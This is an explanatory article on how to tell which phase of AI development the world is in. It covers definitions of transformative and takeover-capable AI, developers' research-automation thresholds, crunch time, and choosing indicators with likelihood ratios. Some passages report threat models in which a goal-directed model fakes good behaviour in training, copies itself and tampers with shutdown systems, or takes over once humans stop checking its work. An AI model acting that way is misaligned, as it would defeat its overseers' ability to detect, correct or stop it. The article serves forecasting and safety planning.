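# How to tell whether transformative AI is imminent: phases of AI development and the signs that separate them

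## Background: what is being forecast and why the phase matters

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making foundation that wanted a name for the AI developments with the highest possible stakes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it by this effect and left open whether such a system would be conscious or have more than a few human abilities.

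"Comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot of room for judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test. An AI system passes if it could, unaided, do all the work human scientists would do to develop a technology that then drives a change of that size. It also passes if, at about the cost of employing people, it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016. AI-centered technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons passes if it itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

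People tend to underestimate how large a change this is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later waves of technology that some writers count as the second and third industrial revolutions. Consultancies that announce a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller than transformative AI.

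*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides the loose term "transformative" into three grades, all involving change that no motivated group could practically reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did, and a general rise in productivity would be a key sign of it. "Radically transformative" AI is extreme enough to change the course of long-run measures of human progress, and this is the grade that matches Karnofsky's definition. A writer who calls today's AI "transformative" may well mean the electricity grade, which is a much easier claim to defend than the radical one.

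The grades also don't have to arrive in order. Steam power led to a change in the whole of civilization, while nuclear weapons mostly affected war and diplomacy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change without smaller upheavals beforehand as a warning.

### General intelligence and the ability to take over

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. This defines AGI by the machine's abilities, not directly by its effects. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to make AGI measurable with a scale that runs up to systems that outperform everyone. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group, "competent" AGI on that scale does better than at least half of skilled adults. The DeepMind researchers think this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI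 and might set off rapid social change.

AGI is hard to use as a milestone because AI abilities arrive unevenly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry". AI might automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes, and people would then argue indefinitely about whether AGI had arrived. The paper recommends watching specific high-stakes abilities instead, including fully autonomous AI research.

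Takeover-capable AI is an AI system, or many copies of one, that could take control from humanity if it tried, whether or not it would try. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) likewise sets aside why an AI would want to take control and considers only whether it could. Part of its argument is about how many copies could be run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level system already owns the machines to run a great many copies. On Karnofsky's assumptions, it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which would amount to a workforce of similar size. Both figures are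 projections, and Amodei notes that the pace of the physical world could hold the copies back. The definition includes "many copies" because, with a workforce that large, no single copy has to be smarter than a capable person.

A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, yet be unable to do most of what people do. Convergence Analysis imagines a narrow system that ends energy scarcity, which would be transformative but unable to seize power. Another system might be able to take over but fail a strict test for AGI because it couldn't drive a car. And a general system that ran as a handful of expensive copies on one company's servers might, for a time, threaten no one and have no visible effect on the economy.

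For most precautions the ability to take over sets the deadline, because people who have lost control cannot go back and take them.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, divides the development of such a model into stages that often overlap. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections between them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training changes the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths, called the model's weights, are what this expensive process produces.

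Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it in post-training by rewarding outputs they want and penalizing those they do not, using human ratings or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks of the answer. They alternate this with evaluations, which test the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. Engineers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. This makes it an agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

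The next phase is deployment, which an outside observer has to treat carefully because it happens twice. Developers put a model to work inside the company (internal deployment), and they release it to customers or the public (external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organizes the company's safeguards by the same stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests whether they pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and monitors them closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

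Each stage produces different evidence. Training shows how much computing power a developer spends and whether it ever stops a run. Evaluation yields test scores. Internal use shows how much of the developer's own research is done by AI. Release lets outsiders test the model and the economy respond to it.

Internal use is the hardest of these to see from outside, and it comes first. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper that has since been updated, lists later models that developers appear to have used internally before release, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally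 to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

The gap between the models AI companies have and the models the public sees could grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what interviewed researchers expected companies to do with a model good enough to do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it to themselves and a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would never release the large model and would instead sell smaller models trained on its outputs (distillation). The sample is small, but if those who expect companies to keep such a model to themselves are right, anyone who judges by public products will notice a new phase some months after it has begun.

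### Why the last phase might be short

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is the acceleration that might follow, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. AI research is intellectual work, so once AI can do most of it, better AI makes research faster, which in turn produces better AI. Whether that loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

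*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the disagreement about what this would look like from outside. On the rapid view, the acceleration could happen entirely inside AI laboratories before the new systems had any large effect on the economy. On the gradual view, weaker systems will already have changed the world radically by the time AI matches people in every area, with plenty of warning for everyone. The two views may be closer than they look. The review cites a quantitative model of the process in which, under many possible assumptions, the world has already changed substantially by the time AI reaches full human level. The review also notes that progress could be gradual after AGI even if AGI arrives soon.

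A short final phase is dangerous because it leaves little time to find mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a system with goals of its own might fake good behavior during training and wait. By the time anyone found out, it could have copied itself widely and tampered with the systems meant to shut it down. Researchers might catch such a model if they had years to look, but they have much less chance if they have only months and the models keep changing during that time.

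### Why action depends on the phase

Some protective measures, such as very strict security for model weights, are too burdensome to adopt early but useless if adopted late. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. While a model is mainly a commercial product, a theft hurts the developer's business and helps a rival. Once the model can do AI research, the thief gains a research workforce, and perhaps the start of an intelligence explosion that nobody else can supervise.

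In a comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will have to achieve, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that security needs to be very strong once AI multiplies a developer's total output of AI research by more than five. At that point, the AI's weights need protection against attacks by states with very large resources, which is security level 5 or above on the scale of the research organization RAND. Greenblatt objected that *The Checklist* seemed to delay this protection until AI was broadly superhuman, by which time the dramatic speed-up would probably have happened already.

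Security on that scale requires isolated machines, few people with access and slow procedures for everything, so a company that adopts it years before its rivals may no longer be at the frontier by the time it is needed. Even milder measures take time or computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, so that it could harden its research environments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer might willingly accept that overhead for a year in which its models are dangerous, but would probably be less willing to accept it for ten years in which they are not.

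Acting too late does more harm than acting too early, because no one can recall a stolen copy. Strict security also takes time to build. If the dangerous phase may last only months, a developer that waits for certainty will still be building when the phase ends, so it has to act when it judges that the phase is close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early risk useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

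### A date and a phase

Most public argument about transformative AI is about when it will arrive. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* gave a typical forecast: a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Someone could accept all three numbers and still not know whether this year's models need stricter security. Identifying the phase means judging where development stands now and what the next models are likely to be able to do.

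Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded and which event the forecaster has in mind. Karnofsky cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of about 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group of the researchers, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave a median of about 2138, although the first should quickly lead to the second. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish the invention of a method from the making of products, people's decisions to use them, and the slow spread through firms, laws and habits. Two forecasters can give years far apart without disagreeing if one means invention and the other means spread. Muehlhauser suggests that an outcome can also become all but certain long before it is visible. By 1810, in his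 example, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, though most had not yet happened.

Judging which phase AI development is in avoids some of these problems, since it doesn't require extrapolating over decades. But it is difficult because the present may look ordinary. Karnofsky compares the situation to water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and will boil at 212, but shows no bubbles yet. In January 2020, there were few cases of COVID-19 and no general sense of emergency, but the growth in cases already let some people foresee full hospitals and closed schools. People know how to measure how close water is to boiling, but they don't know what to measure for AI or what level to watch for. Karnofsky reports watching one researcher call a new result huge while another called it a minor advance, and he found no scale of AI ability that experts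 would not fiercely dispute.

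## Define the phases and the boundaries between them

Several researchers and companies have published schemes that divide AI development into phases. They roughly agree on the order of events but disagree about which event ends one phase and begins the next. As a result, two people who agree on the facts can place the same month in different phases.

The schemes define the boundaries between phases by four kinds of criteria: what models can do, how AI is made (above all, how much of the work AI does itself), what developers expect of their next models, and what has changed in the outside world.

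### What models can do

*The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, divides a developer's safety work into three chapters according to how capable the developer's strongest models are. In chapter 1, preparation, those models are not yet transformative. Chapter 2 begins when they start to be transformative. AI then does much of the safety research, and people can still loosely follow how it works. Chapter 3, life after transformative AI, begins when the best models are broadly superhuman. Bowman left the checklist for this chapter empty because he hoped that governments and other legitimate institutions would be making the big decisions by then.

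Bowman uses "transformative" more narrowly than Karnofsky, to mean AI that could replace a person in any job that people can do remotely, including AI research. This definition strengthens Greenblatt's objection that the top level of security would come too late. Greenblatt expects research to go more than ten times faster, perhaps thirty times, if a model can stand in for a top AI researcher. But in Bowman's chapter 2, research speeds up a lot without exploding, and developers at first need only security that stops all but the most sophisticated state attackers. Bowman lists the top security standard among chapter 2's tasks, but requires developers to meet it only for chapter 3's models.

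Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster research goes with AI than without it, and how easily further improvements come. He doesn't expect an intelligence explosion to have a clear starting point. He gave perhaps a 40% chance that, if transformative AI comes soon, algorithmic progress slows so much that this kind of acceleration stops mattering. But he thinks a security plan also has to work if the acceleration does matter. Bowman took his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters, which assumes that danger rises in step with ability.

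AGI has not worked well as a boundary either. The writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 was more or less AGI already, or could at least pass OpenAI's test for it, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed, as did many others who worry about AI risk. In January 2026, she called for clearer milestones in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits.

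One candidate is "self-sufficient AI", which could keep growing its own population if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee believes it might never happen. Much of their disagreement is about robots and unwritten practical knowledge. Self-sufficiency may come too late to serve as a deadline for precautions, since an AI that still needed people to run power stations might take control first and keep those people working.

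The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a ladder of research skills. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues tell the story of a fictional leading company. Its models begin 2027 able to do most of a research engineer's job and end the year better than all humans at all tasks. The group's later forecasts give names to the rungs:

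- An automated coder can replace a developer's whole coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can replace the researchers as well.
- An AI at the next rung matches top human experts at nearly all mental work.
- A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it.

Coding and research are separate phases because building an experiment takes a different skill from knowing which experiment is worth building. AI researchers call the second skill "research taste". In the scenario, the company's model of January 2027 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its taste only equals that of a company scientist at the 25th percentile. The scenario gives a plausible range for the pace of progress through 2027 of up to about five times faster or slower than in the story, so that year's progress could take from about ten weeks to five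 years.

### How AI is made

*AI 2027* also measures how much AI speeds up AI research, using an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers progress from better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, but not from more computing power. Because it includes the time that experiments take to run, it will usually be lower than the increase in each researcher's productivity.

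Similar numbers can therefore refer to different boundaries. Greenblatt's threshold for top security is a fivefold gain in researchers' productivity. OpenAI's most severe threshold for AI research automation also uses a factor of five, but applies it to elapsed time. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), one sign that a model has crossed it is a sustained series of improvements across model generations that take a fifth as long as equivalent work took in 2024. If experiments are slow, a developer would reach Greenblatt's threshold well before OpenAI's.

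Other developers' thresholds are about replacing people. Google DeepMind's threshold is AI that could fully automate a team working on AI capabilities at about the same total cost. Anthropic's is AI that could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or sharply accelerate development. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to apply. OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" is a more modest milestone of the same kind.

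Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the company's AI development into stages according to how its staff work. Until 2023 they wrote code and documents by hand. From 2023 to 2025 they also copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents could run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates only "20XX", agents build and train new models themselves. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) presents these stages as a continuum of growing autonomy, and Anthropic gives no threshold at which one stage becomes the next.

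Anthropic also describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does a large part of AI development while people choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third and most extreme, AI systems design their own successors, and only the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods limit the pace. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading into the second, which is the same as the transition period.

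A group of 35 researchers in China, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, divides the continuum by who makes the decisions. Their paper of September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, sets out five levels, which The Rundown AI summarizes:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that humans designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
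| 3 and 4 | Also decides what to learn next and how to adapt after deployment |
| 5 | Can redesign the process of improvement itself |

The researchers see self-improving AI as a goal. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they hope it will help with the rising cost of developing models. They classified 491 papers, of which 75.4% were at levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) were already at level 5.

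Those 29 papers show why level 5 alone would be a poor warning sign. Nobody has yet worked out how to make gains continue from one generation of models to the next. A program can rewrite its own method of improvement, gain very little from it and still count as level 5. People can also keep a good deal of control at that level, since the scheme lets them set the objectives, protect the tests and veto releases. The levels describe who decides, but an outside observer also needs to know how fast and how powerful the process is.

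*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, separates two questions: whether an update changes only how the robot does its task or also how it improves, and whether the benefit stays within one task or carries over to others. Combining the answers gives levels 1 to 4. For level 5, an independent evaluator must find that improvement is accelerating, with every update bringing a larger gain than the one before under the same conditions. Few of the other ladders have such a demanding requirement.

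More AI involvement in research does not prove acceleration either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines improvement as recursive when the gains from one cycle increase the capacity to make further gains. The cycle can involve a whole organization of agents, people, automatic tests and machines rather than just a single program rewriting its own code, so anyone who claims to see it has to specify how much people still do and at which steps.

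### Crunch time and what developers expect

"Crunch time" is a possible short period in which most of the decisions that shape the outcome of transformative AI would be made. Writers on AI risk often use the term but disagree about when the period starts and ends.

*Slowing AI*, a series of posts on how to delay dangerous AI, puts crunch time shortly before developers deploy "critical models". By then, stronger models can help with safety research, researchers have a better idea of what the dangerous models will look like, and developers can apply expensive safety measures to the model that needs them. Many of these advantages depend on people realizing that critical models are near. Nobody can observe at the time that they are "shortly before" a critical model, so using this definition requires predictions about models that do not exist yet.

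Developers have to act on such expectations anyway. Bowman wanted tests for dangerous abilities to leave a buffer, so that developers would be warned before the danger was real. Otherwise, a developer could train a model under moderate security and only afterwards find out that it had needed much more.

Cotra, who now works on risk assessment at METR, an AI evaluation organization, used the term differently in a 2026 interview. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* paraphrases her definition as a potentially short window in which AI is powerful enough to accelerate AI research dramatically but is not yet totally beyond human control.

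According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, the leading companies plan to use this window to move a substantial part of the AI labor from further acceleration to protective work. Cotra said the difficulty is that checking everything the AIs do slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they give the AIs the power to take over.

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, wrote that crunch time was "arguably here now". On Cotra's definition, that is mainly a claim about the acceleration of research, and it could be true even if no developer expected to train a takeover-capable model soon.

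Rose Hadshar's *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) defines crunch time by decisions instead of models. It is a period when many important decisions that people can still influence fall close together. A decision is more important if it has a larger effect on how transformative AI turns out and if it is easier to influence. Nobody can influence past decisions, and a government official and an engineer can influence different future ones. On this definition, crunch time might never happen.

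### What has changed in the world

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI sets a boundary of this kind. Once the world has crossed such a boundary, the crossing is hard to dispute, but it may happen years after AI gains the abilities that cause it.

Epoch AI, a research group, gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from across the US economy. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch attributes this to the benchmark, which does not fully capture what the jobs require. Slow adoption by employers would produce the same pattern, so someone who looked only at the economy could not tell which explanation was right.

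The lag could last even through recursive self-improvement. Anthropic notes that AI systems able to build their own successors would not immediately change how factories, markets or societies work. Learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades. For most people, these slower processes would set the pace of change even if research inside an AI company ran as fast as its computers allowed.

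### How far the boundaries can separate

Software engineering shows that AI can cross the four kinds of boundary at different times. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks, but only those that need little original thinking and have results that are easy and inexpensive to check. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The paper also gives a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

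If the forecast is right, someone who draws the line at "AI can do years of expert work" would announce a new phase in 2026, while someone who draws it at fully automated AI research would probably still be waiting two years later. Whether developers expected their next model to be capable of takeover would depend on whether skill at writing software that can be checked carries over to strategy, deception and work in the physical world. Meanwhile, most people outside the software industry might see little change in their jobs.

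### A working scheme

Four phases are enough for deciding on precautions. This table gives the condition for entering each one.

| Phase | Entry condition | Kind of boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-transformative period | The best systems are useful products, and no later condition holds | None, since this is the starting point |
| Transition period | At one or more leading developers, AI does most of the hands-on work of AI research while people set its direction and judge its results | How AI is made |
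| Imminent period | One or more leading developers expect that a model they are training, or will train next, could be takeover-capable | What developers expect |
| Takeover-capable models in existence | At least one trained model, alone or as many copies, could take control from humanity if it tried | What models can do |

A condition holds if even one developer meets it, because a single company's model could take over and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. The latest condition that holds determines the phase.

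"Hands-on work" means writing code, running experiments and analyzing the results. AI does most of it when the parts it does would otherwise take people more than half of the total effort. Counting AI-written lines of code isn't enough to establish this, since a model can write many lines that nobody needed.

In the condition for the imminent period, "could" means a serious chance, say one in ten. A developer meets the condition once it thinks its current or next model has at least that chance of being capable of takeover, even if it does not think this is likely. Being unable to rule it out is not enough, since almost nobody can rule out anything about a model that does not exist yet. The one-in-ten threshold is a convention, but without some such number, two people could agree about a developer's expectations and still disagree about which phase AI development is in.

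The final phase begins when training produces the model, which may be months before release. It begins even if nobody has tested the model for this ability, so people may not know it has begun.

No phase is defined as starting with a change in the wider world. Economic changes are evidence of which phase we are in, but if the definitions depended on them, we could recognize the danger too late to take precautions. Under these definitions, the world can be in the imminent period while the economy looks ordinary.

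The phases don't have to come in order. A new training method might lead a developer to expect a takeover-capable model while people still do most of the research, and the imminent period would then begin without a transition period. Progress might also stall, in which case developers would lower their expectations and the world would return to an earlier phase without ever having had a takeover-capable model.

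A developer can also train a takeover-capable model without expecting to. The world then goes straight into the final phase, skipping the period in which the developer would have put its strictest precautions in place. Outsiders therefore have to compare what developers say they expect with the evidence about what their models can do.

Some precautions should start before the imminent period. Greenblatt's fivefold threshold for top security could be reached during the transition period, when no one yet expects a takeover-capable model. Cotra's crunch time would cover much of the transition period and all of the imminent period, if people are still in control.

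### Whether there will be a single decisive period

The scheme assumes that the phases differ enough to justify different behavior. The idea of crunch time also assumes that the important decisions come close together. Hadshar gives several reasons to doubt this second assumption. The most important decisions may already have been made. People may lose influence gradually as AI takes over more of what they do, without the stakes ever rising suddenly. The decisions may fall into many separate clusters. Officials in Washington may face their hardest choices in a different year from researchers at AI companies. And if AI spreads slowly through society, as normal technologies do, the decisions may be made over decades.

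Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that AI progress can be very fast even if each model is only somewhat better than the last. They argue that a developer could multiply its workforce by 100,000 once it trains an AI that can fully replace its human employees. If those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. People would then have only a few months to make many of the decisions, even if AI ability rose steadily. But the argument depends on research continuing to speed up when far more workers share a limited supply of chips, and gradual progress alone does not make that likely.

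The founder of Resolution, a nonprofit that researches ways to control superintelligence, expects a qualitative change, or "phase shift", as models pass human ability (interviewed in Reed, 2026). The leading companies all have broadly similar plans for controlling such models. The founder thinks these plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If safety methods that work on weaker models may fail on stronger ones, the boundary matters even if ability rises smoothly across it.

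How long the period lasts also matters, and knowing which phase the world is in isn't enough to tell. Hadshar points out that a crunch time of one day has little in common with one of five years, and that one decision by one actor is very different from thousands of decisions by thousands of people. Using the same name for all of these could mislead people who are planning for it. People may also have some choice over the length. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a proposal from the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, to replace a race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

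Even if there is a decisive period, or crunch time, people may not recognize it. AI companies may keep the key information private, and people with money or status at stake may misread what they do see. Hadshar writes that an observer whose probability of being in crunch time jumps from 5% to 65% knows to act, but if that probability hovers at 48% indefinitely, a real crunch time is of little use to anyone. People may also keep disagreeing about whether it is happening because they have different information. A crunch time that only one company knows about would go very differently from one that most of the world knows about.

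A weaker version of the concept can survive these objections. Hadshar suggests using it only within particular fields, with one crunch time for people who work on AI policy in Washington and another for people on a given research program. People can still use it to decide when to stop building up skills and influence and start using them, and it can help many people act together. Much of the preparation is useful whatever pattern the decisions follow.

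The four phases depend less on whether the important decisions come in one cluster or in ten, because an AI that does most of the research at a leading company has changed how that company works either way. The problem of recognition is harder to avoid, because companies can keep their expectations and internal models private. Hadshar proposes that governments, companies and others prepare plans for particular high-impact events. Someone has to choose those events in advance, and in 2023 Hadshar had seen no work on which concrete signs would show that a period of concentrated decisions was beginning.

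## Choose the indicators and fix in advance what they would show

An indicator is something observable whose value is more likely in one phase than in another. Choosing indicators is useful only if some will be clear enough, early enough, to act on. Several writers on AI risk doubt that any will be.

### Whether a clear sign will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for this doubt in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which groups of three students completed a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

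Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people don't want to look frightened, so they act calm and take each other's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm often rings when nothing is burning, so it is weaker evidence of a fire than visible smoke. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but never one that everyone knows everyone else has recognized.

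Even the people closest to a new technology have badly misjudged how soon it would work, so outsiders had little chance of predicting it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

The essay also explains why milestones are easy to dispute. Some people had expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win at chess, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that were of little use for anything else. People learned more about chess than about AI. The first impressive things AI does will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A skeptic can say of any new result that the task was easier than people thought, and will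 sometimes be right.

Some of the quantities behind AI progress, such as the computing power used for training, have grown fairly steadily for years. If AI breakthroughs instead came at random, even a careful forecaster would get no warning. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the player always correctly expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one.

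Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people usually escape danger more gradually, as evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the rest. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. A commenter on Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that alarms can be rare and that this can still be bad, because it means nobody has built a way to make a danger common knowledge.

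Karnofsky's comparison with heating water is about measurement more than social pressure, because a thermometer shows the water warming before it bubbles. Climate scientists similarly forecast from greenhouse gas emissions rather than from the warming so far. Karnofsky doesn't trust "impressiveness" as a measure of AI progress, because AI doesn't gain abilities in the order a pupil does. Computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. AI might match insects, then mice, then monkeys, and show no talent for science until very near the end. Or it might master everything a person can do in one second, then everything a person can do in ten. This last possibility is close to what researchers now measure as a model's time horizon.

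Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to wait until everyone agrees. Evidence still counts when people dispute it, and an organization that only has to decide about its own precautions doesn't need everyone else to be convinced. It does need to decide beforehand which observations it would count as warning signs, because once they occur, there will always be an argument that they are harmless.

### What makes a good indicator

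The first test of an indicator is whether it gives enough warning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A commenter in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that if the canaries collapse only shortly before AGI, people should start worrying much sooner. The warning time needed depends on the precaution. If strong security takes 18 months to build, a sign that appears six months before AGI is too late for building it, but early enough to plan a pause in training.

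An indicator should also be specific, meaning that it rarely appears unless the phase has begun. Many popular signs do badly on this test. RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, rates computing power and capital investment among its most robust signals and particular predicted dates among its least robust. But it uses "robust" to mean that a signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, and such a signal may not be specific. For example, investment in AI would surge just before an intelligence explosion, but also during a bubble.

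The choice of indicators also depends on who can see them. The best evidence of how much AI research is done by AI is in companies' records of their own code, experiments and productivity, which they keep private. Outsiders have to rely on tests of released models and what companies choose to publish.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a quite different version. Developers can also game a threshold by how they interpret it. If crossing it would force a company to slow down, its staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't been crossed.

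Hardly any indicator passes all four tests. Economic statistics are public and hard to fake, but they come late. Internal company records are early and specific, but private. Benchmarks are early and public, but easy to game. It makes sense to combine indicators that fail different tests.

### How far one sign should move a judgement

A likelihood ratio measures how specific a sign is. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The probabilities in the following example are illustrative.

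Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the transition period has begun and an 80% chance that AI development is still pre-transformative. Those are odds of 1 to 4. The official has also decided in advance that a model would by now have passed a certain hard coding benchmark with 80% probability if the transition had begun, and with 20% probability if it had not. Then a model passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the rule for updating is:

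new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%. If no model had passed, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. The official has to count the signs that fail to appear as well as those that do, because otherwise the estimate can only rise.

A less specific sign raises the probability much less. Suppose AI companies' revenue doubles, and the official had given this a 90% chance if the transition had begun and 75% if it had not. The ratio of these chances is only 1.2, so the probability that the transition has begun rises from 20% to 23%.

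Now suppose that the model passes a second coding benchmark, which taken alone is exactly as informative as the first. The second pass adds less evidence than the first did, because the two benchmarks contain similar tasks and developers train for both at once, so a model that passes one will probably pass the other in either phase. Multiplying the odds by 4 again, which would give 80%, would be correct only if, within each phase, the chance of passing one benchmark were the same whether or not the model passed the other. Say that after a first pass, the chance of a second is 95% in the transition period and 80% in the pre-transformative period. The second pass then has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19.

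An independent sign would add far more evidence. Suppose a leading developer stops hiring research engineers, and this also has a ratio of 4. The sign could mislead if the company is just short of money, but a shortage of money would not also raise a benchmark score.

| What the official has seen | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the transition has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 20% |
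| A pass on one coding benchmark | 4 | 50% |
| Passes on two similar coding benchmarks | 4.75 | 54% |
| A pass on one coding benchmark and the halt in hiring | 16 | 80% |

At 1.19 each, about eight more coding benchmarks would shift the official's view as far as the halt in hiring did. The actual number would be higher, since each extra benchmark would add less than the last.

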